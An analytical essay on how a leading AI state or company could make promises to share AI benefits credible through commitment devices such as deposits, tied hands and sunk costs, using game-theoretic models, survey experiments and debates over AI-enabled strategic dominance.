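# Costly commitment devices for making AI benefit-sharing promises credible

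## Why a promise to share AI benefits needs backing

A state or company that leads the world in artificial intelligence may promise to share what it gains from the technology. Several already have. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) cites OpenAI's 2018 charter, whose first principle is "broadly distributed benefits", and China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which has "shared benefits" among its three principles. Such promises are easy to make, but the leader would have to keep them at a time when it may have grown strong enough to refuse and nobody may be able to force it. A commitment device is a step the leader takes now so that it would later be penalized for breaking the promise, or be unable to break it.

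Suppose the United States is the leader in AI and expects to build systems within a few years that outperform people at most mental work. It asks China, its rival, to hold back its largest training runs (the computing jobs that produce new AI models) so that neither country has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. It asks partners such as Taiwan and the Netherlands to keep supplying chips and chip-making machines, and another country with cheap electricity to power new data centers. In return, the United States promises everyone a share of the gains once there are any, so China and the partners have to deliver first.

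### Promise, cooperation, dominance

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models a similar problem, which is how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use overwhelming AI power to end their existence as independent states. In the model, the leader sends a signal, the rival decides whether to start a preventive war, and the leader, once dominant, decides whether to exploit its position. The same sequence fits benefit sharing with small changes. At the date of the promise, the leader says what it will share and may attach a commitment device. At the date of cooperation, the others consider the promise and the device and decide whether to slow down or to supply what the leader wants. At the date of dominance, the leader has powerful AI and decides whether to share what it promised.

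Suppose, for illustration, that keeping the promise would cost the leader 100. When it makes the promise, the others could inflict a loss of 150 on it by withholding chips and energy or by racing ahead themselves, so even a purely self-interested leader would pay. By the time it is dominant, it has the chips and its AI has helped it build substitutes for whatever else the others supplied, so they can inflict a loss of perhaps 20. Defaulting now saves it 80. If it promised a percentage of its gains instead of a fixed sum, keeping the promise also costs more by then, so defaulting saves even more.

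Even without backing, a very rich leader might keep its word because it would hardly notice the cost. Patell and Guest think it would also still lose something if everyone came to see it as a tyrant, but they doubt that this loss of reputation could make a promise credible by itself. States usually hold each other to account because they expect to deal with each other again, and a dominant state may no longer care how those dealings go. The people in charge may also have changed by the time the promise comes due.

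The leader also loses if its promise isn't credible. China can foresee that a dominant United States would have little reason to pay, and refuse to slow down. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the two countries, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In that model, mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, yet the two sides end up sabotaging each other. So even a leader that fully intends to share has a selfish reason to look for a way to bind itself.

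Patell and Guest call a commitment credible if the other side believes that the leader will uphold it. Game theorists also require that keeping the commitment be rational for the leader when the time comes. People might believe a trusted president's promise even if keeping it would not be rational later. The stricter test is safer for a partner that hands over its chips today and gets paid in ten years.

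### What the leader could share

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider societal benefits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The safety condition is reasonable, since some AI systems may be too dangerous to share. But a reluctant leader could use it as an excuse by calling any system too dangerous, so a promise with this condition would need somebody else to judge whether that was true.

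The simplest benefit to share is money, whether as cash transfers, company equity or a share of tax revenue. Once a partner has spent the money, the leader cannot easily get it back, but future installments depend on the leader keeping its promise. Access to AI is easier to withdraw. Most access today is through interfaces to models on the leader's own computers, which the leader can switch off within hours. Handing over the inputs to AI development (chips, data, training methods) gives the recipient something it can keep, which also makes sharing them riskier for the leader. The leader can also offer security benefits, such as defensive cyber tools, protection in a war, or a promise not to build certain weapons. A partner may not find out whether the leader will honor a security guarantee until it needs the help.

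A leader could also share decision rights, such as a vote on when it trains or releases its most advanced systems, or a veto over some uses of them. These rights are a share of control, not a benefit in the sense above, and a leader will give them up last even though a rival may want them most. If China gives up its own frontier program in exchange for revenue and access, it depends on American goodwill for both. A working veto over the systems that produce the revenue would give China some means of enforcing the rest of the bargain, which a seat on a committee that the leader can ignore would not.

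Poorer countries have their own reasons for suspicion. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that "sharing" may really mean dependency. They cite earlier promises that lapsed without anyone needing overwhelming power to break them. Countries have given researchers access to their genetic resources under international agreements but have usually failed to get the resulting benefits, including pandemic products. The United Nations called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, but most countries remain far behind in using space technology.

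### States and companies

A court can order a company to honor a contract for as long as the company's government is willing and able to enforce the order, but no court has similar power over a powerful state. Even so, a company may be unable to deliver what its managers promised, because its government can tax it, take it over, or forbid it to export. A mission statement about benefiting everyone also gives a foreign partner little basis to sue.

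The two are also hard to separate. Patell and Guest give three reasons for treating American companies' AI as potential state power. The government already buys from these companies, with awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that have a ceiling of $200 million. It may form closer ties with them in future. And adversaries may assume close ties whether or not they exist, as Chinese military researchers did when they took the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. A rival offered a deal by an American company will therefore want to know what the US government would do. A government making the offer has the opposite problem, because most of the gains it promises would first arise inside private firms.

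### Which motives need a binding promise

Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for benefit sharing into three groups: spreading economic and social gains, helping low- and middle-income countries control their own technology, and serving geopolitical ends. Readers can also use their account to sort these motives by how much each depends on a binding promise, though Dennis and colleagues do not do this themselves.

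Some sharing needs no backing. The United States shares space surveillance data with other governments, including China, because a satellite collision would hurt everyone. Sharing defensive cyber tools or early warning of pandemics can also benefit the giver each time. Sharing to win partners and markets serves the giver's interest too, at least while the United States and China compete for them. Development aid needs no promise if the leader pays for it now, since a power grid built by 2026 does not depend on anyone's intentions in 2036.

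A promise to share AI benefits needs more backing when recipients plan around it. A country that builds its public services on a foreign AI system and then loses access may end up more dependent than before. Dennis and colleagues expect benefit-sharing schemes to need commitment and accountability mechanisms. A promise to support workers displaced by AI has a similar weakness, because the payments would fall due just when the workers' labor had lost value, and with it their bargaining power. Countries that depend on labor-intensive exports could be in the same position.

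A bargain over safety standards partly enforces itself if the leader grants access to its AI for as long as a country follows the agreed rules, because each side can stop when the other stops. That no longer works if the country has dismantled something it cannot quickly rebuild.

A binding promise matters most when the motive for sharing benefits is to slow a race. Dennis and colleagues argue that a trailing state could gain more by investing less in its own AI and taking a share of the leader's gains than by trying to win, provided the leader's commitments are credible. They also cite modeling by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, which suggests that sharing the technology itself may narrow the gap, improve the trailing state's odds and draw it into a race it would otherwise have skipped. So what the leader shares matters, as well as whether its promise is binding. The same applies if an extremely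 dominant United States wanted to reassure competitors about their basic economic and security interests, a case Dennis and colleagues raise briefly.

### Could anyone become that dominant?

Much of the worry depends on the idea that AI could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to secure their preferred outcomes against all others and to keep that position indefinitely. Whether AI could do this is disputed.

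*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lays out the argument that advanced AI enables new weapons and defenses, and that beyond a certain point the leader's advantage holds or keeps growing. It quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough. The obstacle is nuclear retaliation, but proponents of this view see several ways around it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes fears that AI could find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defense possible. Jim Mitre's Senate testimony, RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, raises the prospect of a "splendid first cyber strike". Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a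 large AI lead could let a nuclear power disarm its rivals.

The most detailed reply is by the political scientist James Fearon, in the RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that to escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that disarms its opponent or a near-perfect defense. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or even keep missile submarines in a lake. A cyberattack on command systems would probably wear off, so the attacker would have to follow it with force or overthrow the government. Missile defense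 would not be enough either, because the other side could smuggle a bomb in or deliver it by underwater drone. As an example of the protection nuclear weapons give, Fearon cites North Korea, which has a tiny economy but which the United States still cannot safely invade.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made a similar argument in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. According to a summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, if 5 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal survives, it can still do vast damage to the United States. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the separate possibility that an AI that would overwhelm a country using today's systems may give no such advantage over a rival whose AI is only slightly behind.

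The sceptics' argument about confidence is strong, since it is hard to see how a leading state could become sure enough of an untested strike to risk its cities on it. Their argument about time is weaker, because many of the countermeasures they cite have to be in place before the attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that states take very long to modify strategic defense systems, and that faster science could outrun them. Fearon partly answers this by arguing that the leading state would also have to manufacture its inventions and get its military to adopt them. The disagreement probably depends on which side's delays would matter more, and nobody has evidence that settles that question.

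Even if the sceptics are entirely right, much of the problem would remain for benefit sharing, because a leader can fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage and still be strong enough to default. Fearon's argument applies to nuclear-armed states on matters they care about intensely. Most of the countries that might receive a share of AI's gains have no nuclear weapons, and those that do would be very unlikely to threaten nuclear war over a missed payment. North Korea's arsenal deters an American invasion, but North Korea could not use it to make the United States pay a debt.

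### Fear of dominance, and dominance that passes

The others choose at the date of cooperation, before anyone knows how the dispute will turn out, so they act on what they expect. Karl Mueller argues more generally, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its real state. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first mover would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. How far a frightened state would go is uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, but that either might risk nuclear war, as in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop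 a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

A country may refuse to cooperate out of much less fear than that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese planners see a 30 percent chance of the United States becoming dominant, and assume that it would then pay nothing but would otherwise pay in full. They would value a promised share of 100 at 70. If slowing down costs them 80, they decline, even though they think American dominance is unlikely. A device that would force payment in just half of the bad cases raises the promise's value to 85, so they accept. Patell and Guest reach the same view about war, arguing that a rival unsure whether dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it, or whether it would abuse that dominance needs less reassurance than one that is certain of all three.

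The problem is also smaller when the others expect the lead to be temporary, because the commitment then has to hold only until they catch up or find some other source of strength. A leader that expects to need its suppliers again in five years also has an ordinary reason to keep paying them. But it could use those five years to make its lead permanent, and its partners may not be able to tell whether it is doing so.

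## Tying hands, sinking costs and refundable deposits

A partner that cannot tell what the leader intends can look at how much the leader is willing to give up to be believed. It can also ask for an arrangement under which the leader would lose so much by defaulting that its intentions stop mattering. Scholars of international relations study both as costly signals, and most start from the distinction Fearon (1997) drew in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* between sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it spends something now that it can't recover, whatever it does later. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a loss only if it later breaks its word.

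Fearon was writing mainly about threats. Mobilizing troops sinks costs, because the government pays for them whether or not there is a war. A president who publicly commits to defending an ally ties his hands, because voters may punish him for backing down. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) describes mobilization as doing both, since the troops cost money and improve the odds of winning. In Slantchev's model, which includes both effects, leaders can bluff.

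### Four kinds of cost

A government incurs sunk costs up front, whatever it does next. The costs of tying its hands come later and depend on what it does. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds the two remaining combinations. Installment costs come later, and the government incurs them whatever it does. Reducible costs come up front, but the government can recover them by doing what it said it would. The examples below assume that the United States is the leader and has promised its partners a share of its AI revenue.

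| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost by keeping its promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | It builds power plants in partner countries |
| Installment | Later | No | It signs a contract it cannot escape to run those plants for 20 years |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | The president announces what the country owes, so that default would cost him support |
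| Reducible | Now | Yes | It deposits $50 billion with a third party and gets it back as it pays its partners |

Real measures usually combine these mechanisms. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad. The special infrastructure for storing the weapons is a sunk cost of $384 million, and maintaining one base is an installment cost of about $260 million a year by Quek's estimate. An AI data center in a partner country would also combine sunk and installment costs, and it would work like a deposit if the host could seize it after a default.

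Quek also distinguishes installments that a government cannot escape from those it could stop paying. A promise to send partners a percentage of AI revenue every year is of the second kind. It looks like a costly commitment when announced, but a dominant leader can cancel next year's payment, so something else must make the promise credible.

Governments have used reducible costs to make threats credible. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he also evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo Bay. The evacuation was costly at the time but would have saved lives if fighting had started. Patell and Guest reverse this idea, so that the leader recovers its money by holding back. They admit that governments have almost no experience using such costs to reassure others.

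### A leader whose intentions are hidden

Patell and Guest model each kind of cost in a game where the leader sends a signal, the rival can start a preventive war, and the leader becomes dominant if there is no war. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. Its signal costs *m*, and a war would cost each side *c*. An aggressive leader gains *V* by exploiting its dominance, while a restrained leader gains nothing from doing so. The rival loses more than *c* if the leader exploits its dominance. If the leader does not, both sides get zero, apart from any signaling cost the leader cannot recover.

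Suppose that *V* is 100, *c* is 20 and the rival's loss is 80. An aggressive leader then faces these payoffs:

| Signal | Exploits its dominance | Holds back | Rival starts a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 100 − *m* | 0 | −20 |
| Sunk cost | 100 − *m* | −*m* | −20 − *m* |
| Installment cost | 100 − *m* | −*m* | −20 |
| Deposit | 100 − *m* | 0 | −20 − *m* |

If the leader ties its hands with a penalty of 60, an aggressive leader would still gain 40 by exploiting its dominance, so it would. Once the penalty reaches 100, it has nothing to gain and holds back. This is the condition that *m* must be at least *V*. When it holds, the rival doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces.

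A penalty below 100 has no effect in this game. An aggressive leader can accept it as readily as a restrained one, since the penalty applies only if the leader later decides that exploiting its dominance is worth the penalty. The rival therefore learns nothing from the signal and keeps its prior belief. It will risk a loss of 80 to avoid a certain loss of 20 only if it puts the chance of facing an aggressive leader at 25 percent or less.

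Tying hands does reveal intentions in one case, when an aggressive leader is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight now than promise to hold back. With these numbers, that fear would have to count for at least 20 in the leader's calculation, and the penalty would have to be at least 120.

Sunk costs do worse because an aggressive leader will burn any amount that a restrained one will. A restrained leader gains only by avoiding a war that would cost it 20, so it will burn at most 20 to reassure the rival. An aggressive leader avoids the same war and also gets its chance at 100, so it will burn up to 120. Sunk costs also don't deter the leader from exploiting its position once it is dominant, since the money is gone either way and exploitation is still worth an extra 100. Sunk costs can work for threats because a country that is willing to fight may accept costs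 that a bluffer would not. With reassurance, however, the leader that the rival most wants to screen out gains the most from being believed. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

The deposit has to meet the same condition as tied hands, with *m* at least 100. But a tied-hands penalty only works if somebody can impose it on a dominant leader, and there may be nobody who can. With a deposit, the leader hands over the money while the others still have leverage, and the third party later only has to refuse to give it back. A restrained leader can also afford a deposit much larger than the 20 it would be willing to burn, because it expects to get the money back.

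Patell and Guest count deposits among the more promising signals, but doubt that anyone could make them large enough. The model also leaves out the chance that a dominant leader could take the deposit back by force, or grow so rich that it no longer cared about the money. In the model, the leader loses its deposit even if the rival attacks anyway, for a total loss of 120, so a real leader would insist on a clause returning the money in that case.

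### Would an audience impose the penalty?

Audience costs are the easiest way to tie hands, since a president can create them with a speech. There is some evidence that they matter in ordinary disputes. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates that raising a country's audience costs makes it stand firm more often in 78 percent of the country pairings studied, and makes its opponent concede more often in 75 percent. But Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

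A promise to share is harder for an audience to enforce than a threat. Voters may punish a president for backing down from a threat because they feel he has humiliated the country, but if he stops sending AI revenue abroad, the money stays at home. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries if doing so seemed to benefit the United States. But they cite a survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. They also suggest that voters might resent default more if the country had already spent heavily on the promise, which would make sunk costs modestly useful.

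A leader could make breaking the promise more visible. Patell and Guest propose giving Congress a stronger role in decisions to use force, so that a president could not quietly break a promise of restraint. The equivalent for benefit sharing would be a law under which payments continue unless Congress votes to stop them. This would probably protect the promise from one impatient president, but it would do little if Congress also wanted the money.

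Governments may not want to bind themselves this tightly. Scholars have treated tying hands as a standard way to make threats credible since the 1950s, when the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory to explain how states could do so. But Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoid tying their hands because they value flexibility. A leader that expects AI to change its circumstances radically has even more reason to stay flexible.

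### When intentions change

The discussion so far has assumed that the leader's type is fixed, but a restrained government may lose an election, or the same people may come to want more as dominance gets closer. This is the type shift problem. Before dismantling his nuclear program in 2003, Muammar al-Gadhafi of Libya sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. Eight years later, under a different president, the United States intervened militarily against his regime. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) describes this as arguably a broken promise. It also cites Bismarck, whose record of restraint after defeating Austria and France helped to delay a Franco-Russian alliance for decades, until his successors undid his work.

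Patell and Guest add a probability *p* that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it becomes dominant. If the rival holds off, it expects to lose *p* times 80. If it attacks, it loses 20 for certain. It therefore holds off only if *p* is at most 20/80, or 25 percent. In general, cooperation survives only if *p* is at most *c* (here 20) divided by the loss the rival would suffer if the leader turned aggressive (here 80). A rival that stands to lose more can therefore accept less political risk. At a loss of 200, the limit falls to 10 percent.

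Even a 25 percent limit is hard to meet over a long period. If dominance is ten years away and a restrained government has a 3 percent chance each year of being permanently replaced by an aggressive one, the total risk is about 26 percent. The formula also assumes that the rival is sure the leader is restrained today. If the rival starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the leader is already aggressive, it can tolerate only about a 17 percent chance of a later change.

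But the formula applies only if the penalty is too small to stop the leader after it has changed. A penalty of 100 would still restrain a newly aggressive leader that valued exploitation at 100, so the rival would have no reason to care about the change, but it would not restrain one that valued exploitation at 150. A designer who worries about future governments should therefore make the penalty large enough to deter the worst plausible successor. Appointing officials with a record of restraint, which Patell and Guest also suggest, gives evidence about the present government but much less about its successors. Regular diplomacy may help more, since it gives the others a chance to notice changes in the leader's intentions.

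### From holding back to paying out

Patell and Guest's model is about whether a dominant power will refrain from attacking, and a promise to share differs in several ways. Those who distrust the leader can withhold supplies or refuse to slow down, which is much less drastic than going to war. They also risk less, because a partner that never gets its share still exists. And by breaking its promise, the leader gains roughly the amount it owes, which may be far less than the value of dominating the world. These differences make a sufficient deposit easier to imagine.

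In the earlier example, the Chinese planners were promised 100 and would give up 80 by slowing down, so slowing down is worthwhile if the chance of default is at most 20 percent. This threshold comes from the same formula with different quantities. It is the net gain of 20 they forgo by refusing, divided by the 100 they lose if the United States defaults instead of paying.

Sunk costs also become more useful because the spending can benefit the partner directly, apart from any signal it sends. In the model the leader burns the money, but if a leader builds a power plant in a partner country, the partner keeps the plant. If the United States handed over 30 of the promised 100 immediately, the planners could tolerate about a 29 percent chance that it would default on the rest.

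Upfront payments are still weak evidence of good intentions, though. Suppose again that keeping the promise costs the leader 100, and that the loss the others can inflict on it falls from 150 to 20 once it is dominant. A leader that intends to keep the promise would spend up to 50 upfront to win their cooperation. One that intends to default would spend up to 130, because it expects to keep the 100 and lose only 20. A refundable deposit of 80 would remove the gain from defaulting.

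The assumption that a restrained leader gains nothing from dominance is the one that fits benefit sharing worst. Such a leader would hold back from an attack without any commitment device. But almost any government gains something by not paying a bill, even one that sincerely meant to pay when it made the promise. So a promise to share benefits needs some backing even when everyone agrees that the leader is well-intentioned.

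Dropping this assumption also helps, because penalties no longer have to be all or nothing. Suppose the rival thinks the leader would gain 30 by breaking its promise with 65 percent probability, 70 with 20 percent, and 100 with 15 percent. With no penalty, the leader defaults in every case. A penalty of 70, which looked useless with only two types of leader, cuts the chance of default to 15 percent, which is low enough for cooperation in both the war example and the Chinese planners' case.

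The conclusion that sunk costs reveal nothing also depends on the simplification that war would be equally bad for both types. If a restrained leader valued avoiding war at 150, it could burn 130, which an aggressive leader would not match. But the difference in how much they dread war has to be at least as large as everything the aggressive leader hopes to gain, which seems unlikely when it hopes to gain dominance.

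The penalty is also certain in the model. If there is only an even chance that anyone imposes it, the penalty has to be twice as large. Uncertain enforcement matters more for sharing than for attack, because an attack is hard to miss, whereas a leader can pay late, define its AI revenue narrowly, or deliver 70 percent and dispute the rest. On the other hand, the leader is certain to become dominant in the model. If the rival sees only an even chance of this, and expects no harm otherwise, it can accept a 50 percent chance that the leader's intentions will change, instead of 25 percent.

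### How people respond to costly signals

These results assume that everyone calculates correctly. Quek tested how people actually react, with 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly, and rated X's likelihood of carrying out the threat from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

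| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Among small costs, only reducible ones made the threat more believable. High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs also helped, but the difference between high installment costs and no cost was not statistically significant. Quek suggests that people may find it natural for somebody who has already paid to want the money back.

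This is encouraging for deposits, but the wording of the four descriptions must have affected the answers. At a cost of zero, all four describe the same costless threat, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. At the highest cost, reducible costs and tied hands score almost the same. The experiment also told people that the penalty would be paid, whereas the main doubt about a dominant leader is whether it would pay. High sunk costs persuaded respondents, but the experiment tested threats, and in Patell and Guest's model such costs should persuade nobody when the sender is offering reassurance.

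Cebul and his coauthors tested reassurance in March 2018 by giving 1,028 Americans a fictional crisis set in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan. They varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a territorial agreement with Vietnam for five years or had pressed Vietnam for more. They then asked respondents whether China would still challenge the American military presence if the United States gave in.

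Cebul and colleagues found that Chinese superiority lowered respondents' confidence in China's assurances by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, while a record of restraint raised it by 0.34. The record also made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand, and there was no sign that it had a smaller effect when China was stronger. But superiority also raised the credibility of China's threats by 0.40 points, so on balance respondents resisted a stronger China less, even though they trusted its assurances less. Partners might likewise cooperate with a leader in AI only because they are afraid to refuse.

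The effects on trust are fairly small, and regional military superiority is far less than dominance over everyone. A good record might reassure partners about a leader that still expects to need them. Cebul and colleagues note that resolving doubts about a state's character does not remove its incentive to break a promise later, unless it values its reputation so much that breaking the promise would leave it worse off.

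## What a dominant leader could still undo

A commitment device has to work when the leader most wants to escape it, and by then the leader may be much richer and stronger than when it accepted the device. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A sum that looks enormous today, for example, may be trivial to a country with powerful AI. Devices should therefore be judged by how much of them the leader could still undo after becoming dominant. Few devices are strictly irreversible, but a device is good enough if undoing it would leave the leader worse off than keeping its promise.

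### Four ways out

The leader could take back what it has handed over, build a substitute for whatever the others can withhold, grow so powerful that the penalty no longer deters it, or stop anyone from imposing the penalty. In the examples below, the leader is the United States.

Whether a dominant leader can take back a benefit it has shared depends mostly on what the benefit is. If the United States pays for a vaccination campaign in 2027, it can't undo the vaccinations in 2035. It would have to seize a power plant in another country to get it back, but it can simply switch off remote access to its AI.

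Many partners' only leverage is something they supply, so they lose it if the leader finds a substitute. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a scenario in which the United States produces more than half of the world's output and suddenly stops trading. Output everywhere then falls to a third of its previous level. At today's pace, with output doubling about every 30 years, recovery would take nearly 50 years. If output doubled every year, it would take about 19 months. This arithmetic assumes that growth continues without the missing imports, which is doubtful if one of them is the chip-making equipment that the Dutch company ASML supplies. But the United States could also avoid any fall in output by replacing its suppliers gradually, which is especially plausible according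 to the essay.

A leader can also replace its own constrained machines. Patell and Guest point out that even if existing AI systems or weapons had built-in penalties for breaking a promise, the United States could train new systems without those penalties.

A leader could outgrow a penalty without acting against anyone. As a speculative remedy, Patell and Guest suggest that the leader could deposit things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts, or that the deposit could rise with the size of the leader's economy. But the leader would have to keep paying into a rising deposit, and could stop once it is dominant.

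To stop a penalty, the leader could use force against whoever holds the collateral, change the law, or disable the mechanism that triggers the penalty. It could also pay the holder not to impose the penalty. A third party that has promised to destroy $20 billion worth of American chips after a default gains nothing by destroying them. If the United States stands to gain $100 billion from the default, it can offer that third party a large sum to leave the chips intact.

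### Who has to act after a breach

A benefit that the partner has already enjoyed is the safest kind because nobody has to act to protect it, but it gives the leader no reason to make the next payment.

Some penalties take effect automatically. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious violation. Sanctions would then return after a set period unless the Council voted to continue the relief from them. States that want a penalty usually have to assemble a majority for it, but here the majority was needed to prevent one. The sanctions returned automatically only in law, and governments still had to apply them. Patell and Guest imagine a physical version that could go further, a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centers when it detects an American first strike. The United States could still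 try to fool the sensors or build other data centers before it attacked, though building them would cost money and others might notice.

Other penalties work only if someone who can resist the leader holds the collateral, such as a bank that keeps a deposit or a country that hosts the leader's equipment. The holder must be willing to act under threat from the leader, and must still have the collateral when it decides to act.

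Penalties that rely on courts or public opinion are the most vulnerable, because the leader may control the courts and the public may side with the leader. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that investors around the world should own shares in the companies that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people in all areas. Owning shares does not prevent expropriation, and he lists reducing that risk as a separate part of the plan. *Open global investment comparisons and criticisms* reports the objection that his model assumes strong property rights and no nationalization, which is not true everywhere. China, for example, limits foreign investment. Owners could also lose control to the company's own management. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that after AGI a chief executive might outwit or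 ignore the board and the largest shareholders.

### When the promise holds

A self-interested leader keeps its promise if the loss from breaking it, multiplied by the chance of suffering that loss, is greater than the gain. This is the signaling model's condition with uncertain enforcement added.

Suppose the leader's output is 100, and it promises to pay its partners 10 percent of whatever its output is on a later date. It also puts up collateral worth 20, which it has an 80 percent chance of losing if it defaults. If output is still 100 when the payment is due, defaulting saves the leader 10 and costs it 16 on average, so it pays. If output has grown to 1,000, defaulting saves it 100 and still costs 16 on average, so it defaults.

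The promise fails once output passes 160. An economy that doubles every 30 years takes about 20 years to grow that much, but one that doubles every year takes about eight months. For the promise to hold at an output of 1,000, the collateral would have to be worth more than 125, which exceeds the leader's entire output when it made the promise. These figures assume a single payment. If the leader owes a payment every year, defaulting lets it keep all the remaining payments, but it can lose the collateral only once.

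The partners might instead ask for a 10 percent ownership claim on the leader's output, which grows as the output does. The table compares the two, with the claim valued at what its owners can expect to receive.

| Output when payment is due | Leader's gain from default | Expected loss of collateral | Claim, if enforcement is certain | Claim, with a 10% chance of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
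| 100 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 100 | 10 |

At an output of 1,000, the claim is worth 100 if a court will enforce it but only 10 if the chance of enforcement has fallen to 10 percent. A court that only makes the leader pay what it already owed will not deter it, because the leader loses nothing by refusing to pay until ordered. If the chance of enforcement is 50 percent, the court would have to order the leader to pay more than 200 for refusing to cost more, on average, than paying the 100 it owes.

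Partners will have trouble finding one asset that offers both growth and safety. A claim on the leader's output grows with that output, but the leader usually controls what it produces. Chips or gold held as collateral in another country are harder for the leader to reach and depend less on a court, but they don't multiply as its economy grows. Partners can hold some of each, but the collateral may become too small before the claim is large enough to matter, and by then the leader may be able to ignore the claim.

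### Three grades of dominance

How easily the leader could escape its commitments depends on the kind of dominance it has. It might have a temporary lead that others expect to close, produce most of the world's output, or be able to defeat the others militarily without suffering unacceptable retaliation.

| Can the leader ... | Temporary lead | Economic preponderance | Full military supremacy |
|---|---|---|---|
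| take the thing back? | Only what it controls remotely | Also what it can buy back | Almost anything that still exists |
| build a substitute? | Slowly | For most goods | It may not need to, since it can seize supplies |
| outgrow the penalty? | Not by much | Yes, if the penalty is fixed | Only if it has also grown rich |
| stop the penalty? | Mainly in its own courts and politics | Also by paying or pressing the holder | Also by force, unless the penalty is quicker |

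*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) models the boundary between a temporary lead and economic dominance. It tracks the gaps between a leading economy and a follower in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use yields experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. But the follower can copy the leader's technology, and investment takes time. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations under widely varying assumptions. In some, the follower caught up. In others, even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without self-improving AI. The follower could do much more to prevent this while the gap was small. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and works reliably, so it shows what could happen but doesn't predict how likely it is.

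Sytsma uses a hundredfold income gap to identify the severe cases. Between two countries of equal population, a gap that size would make 10 percent of the leader's output worth ten times everything the follower produces. If the follower then stopped all trade, the leader would lose far less than it would save by defaulting, unless the follower supplied something irreplaceable.

Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world explains why size might become an advantage. If a country can turn output into more AI workers and robots, which produce still more output, its growth speeds up as it gets larger, and the bigger economy pulls away. Two economies growing at the same steady rate would instead keep their relative sizes. To outgrow the rest of the world alone, a country would need more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it.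 The United States has about a quarter, and the essay estimates that a rise in share comparable to Britain's in the industrial revolution would take it to about 70 percent.

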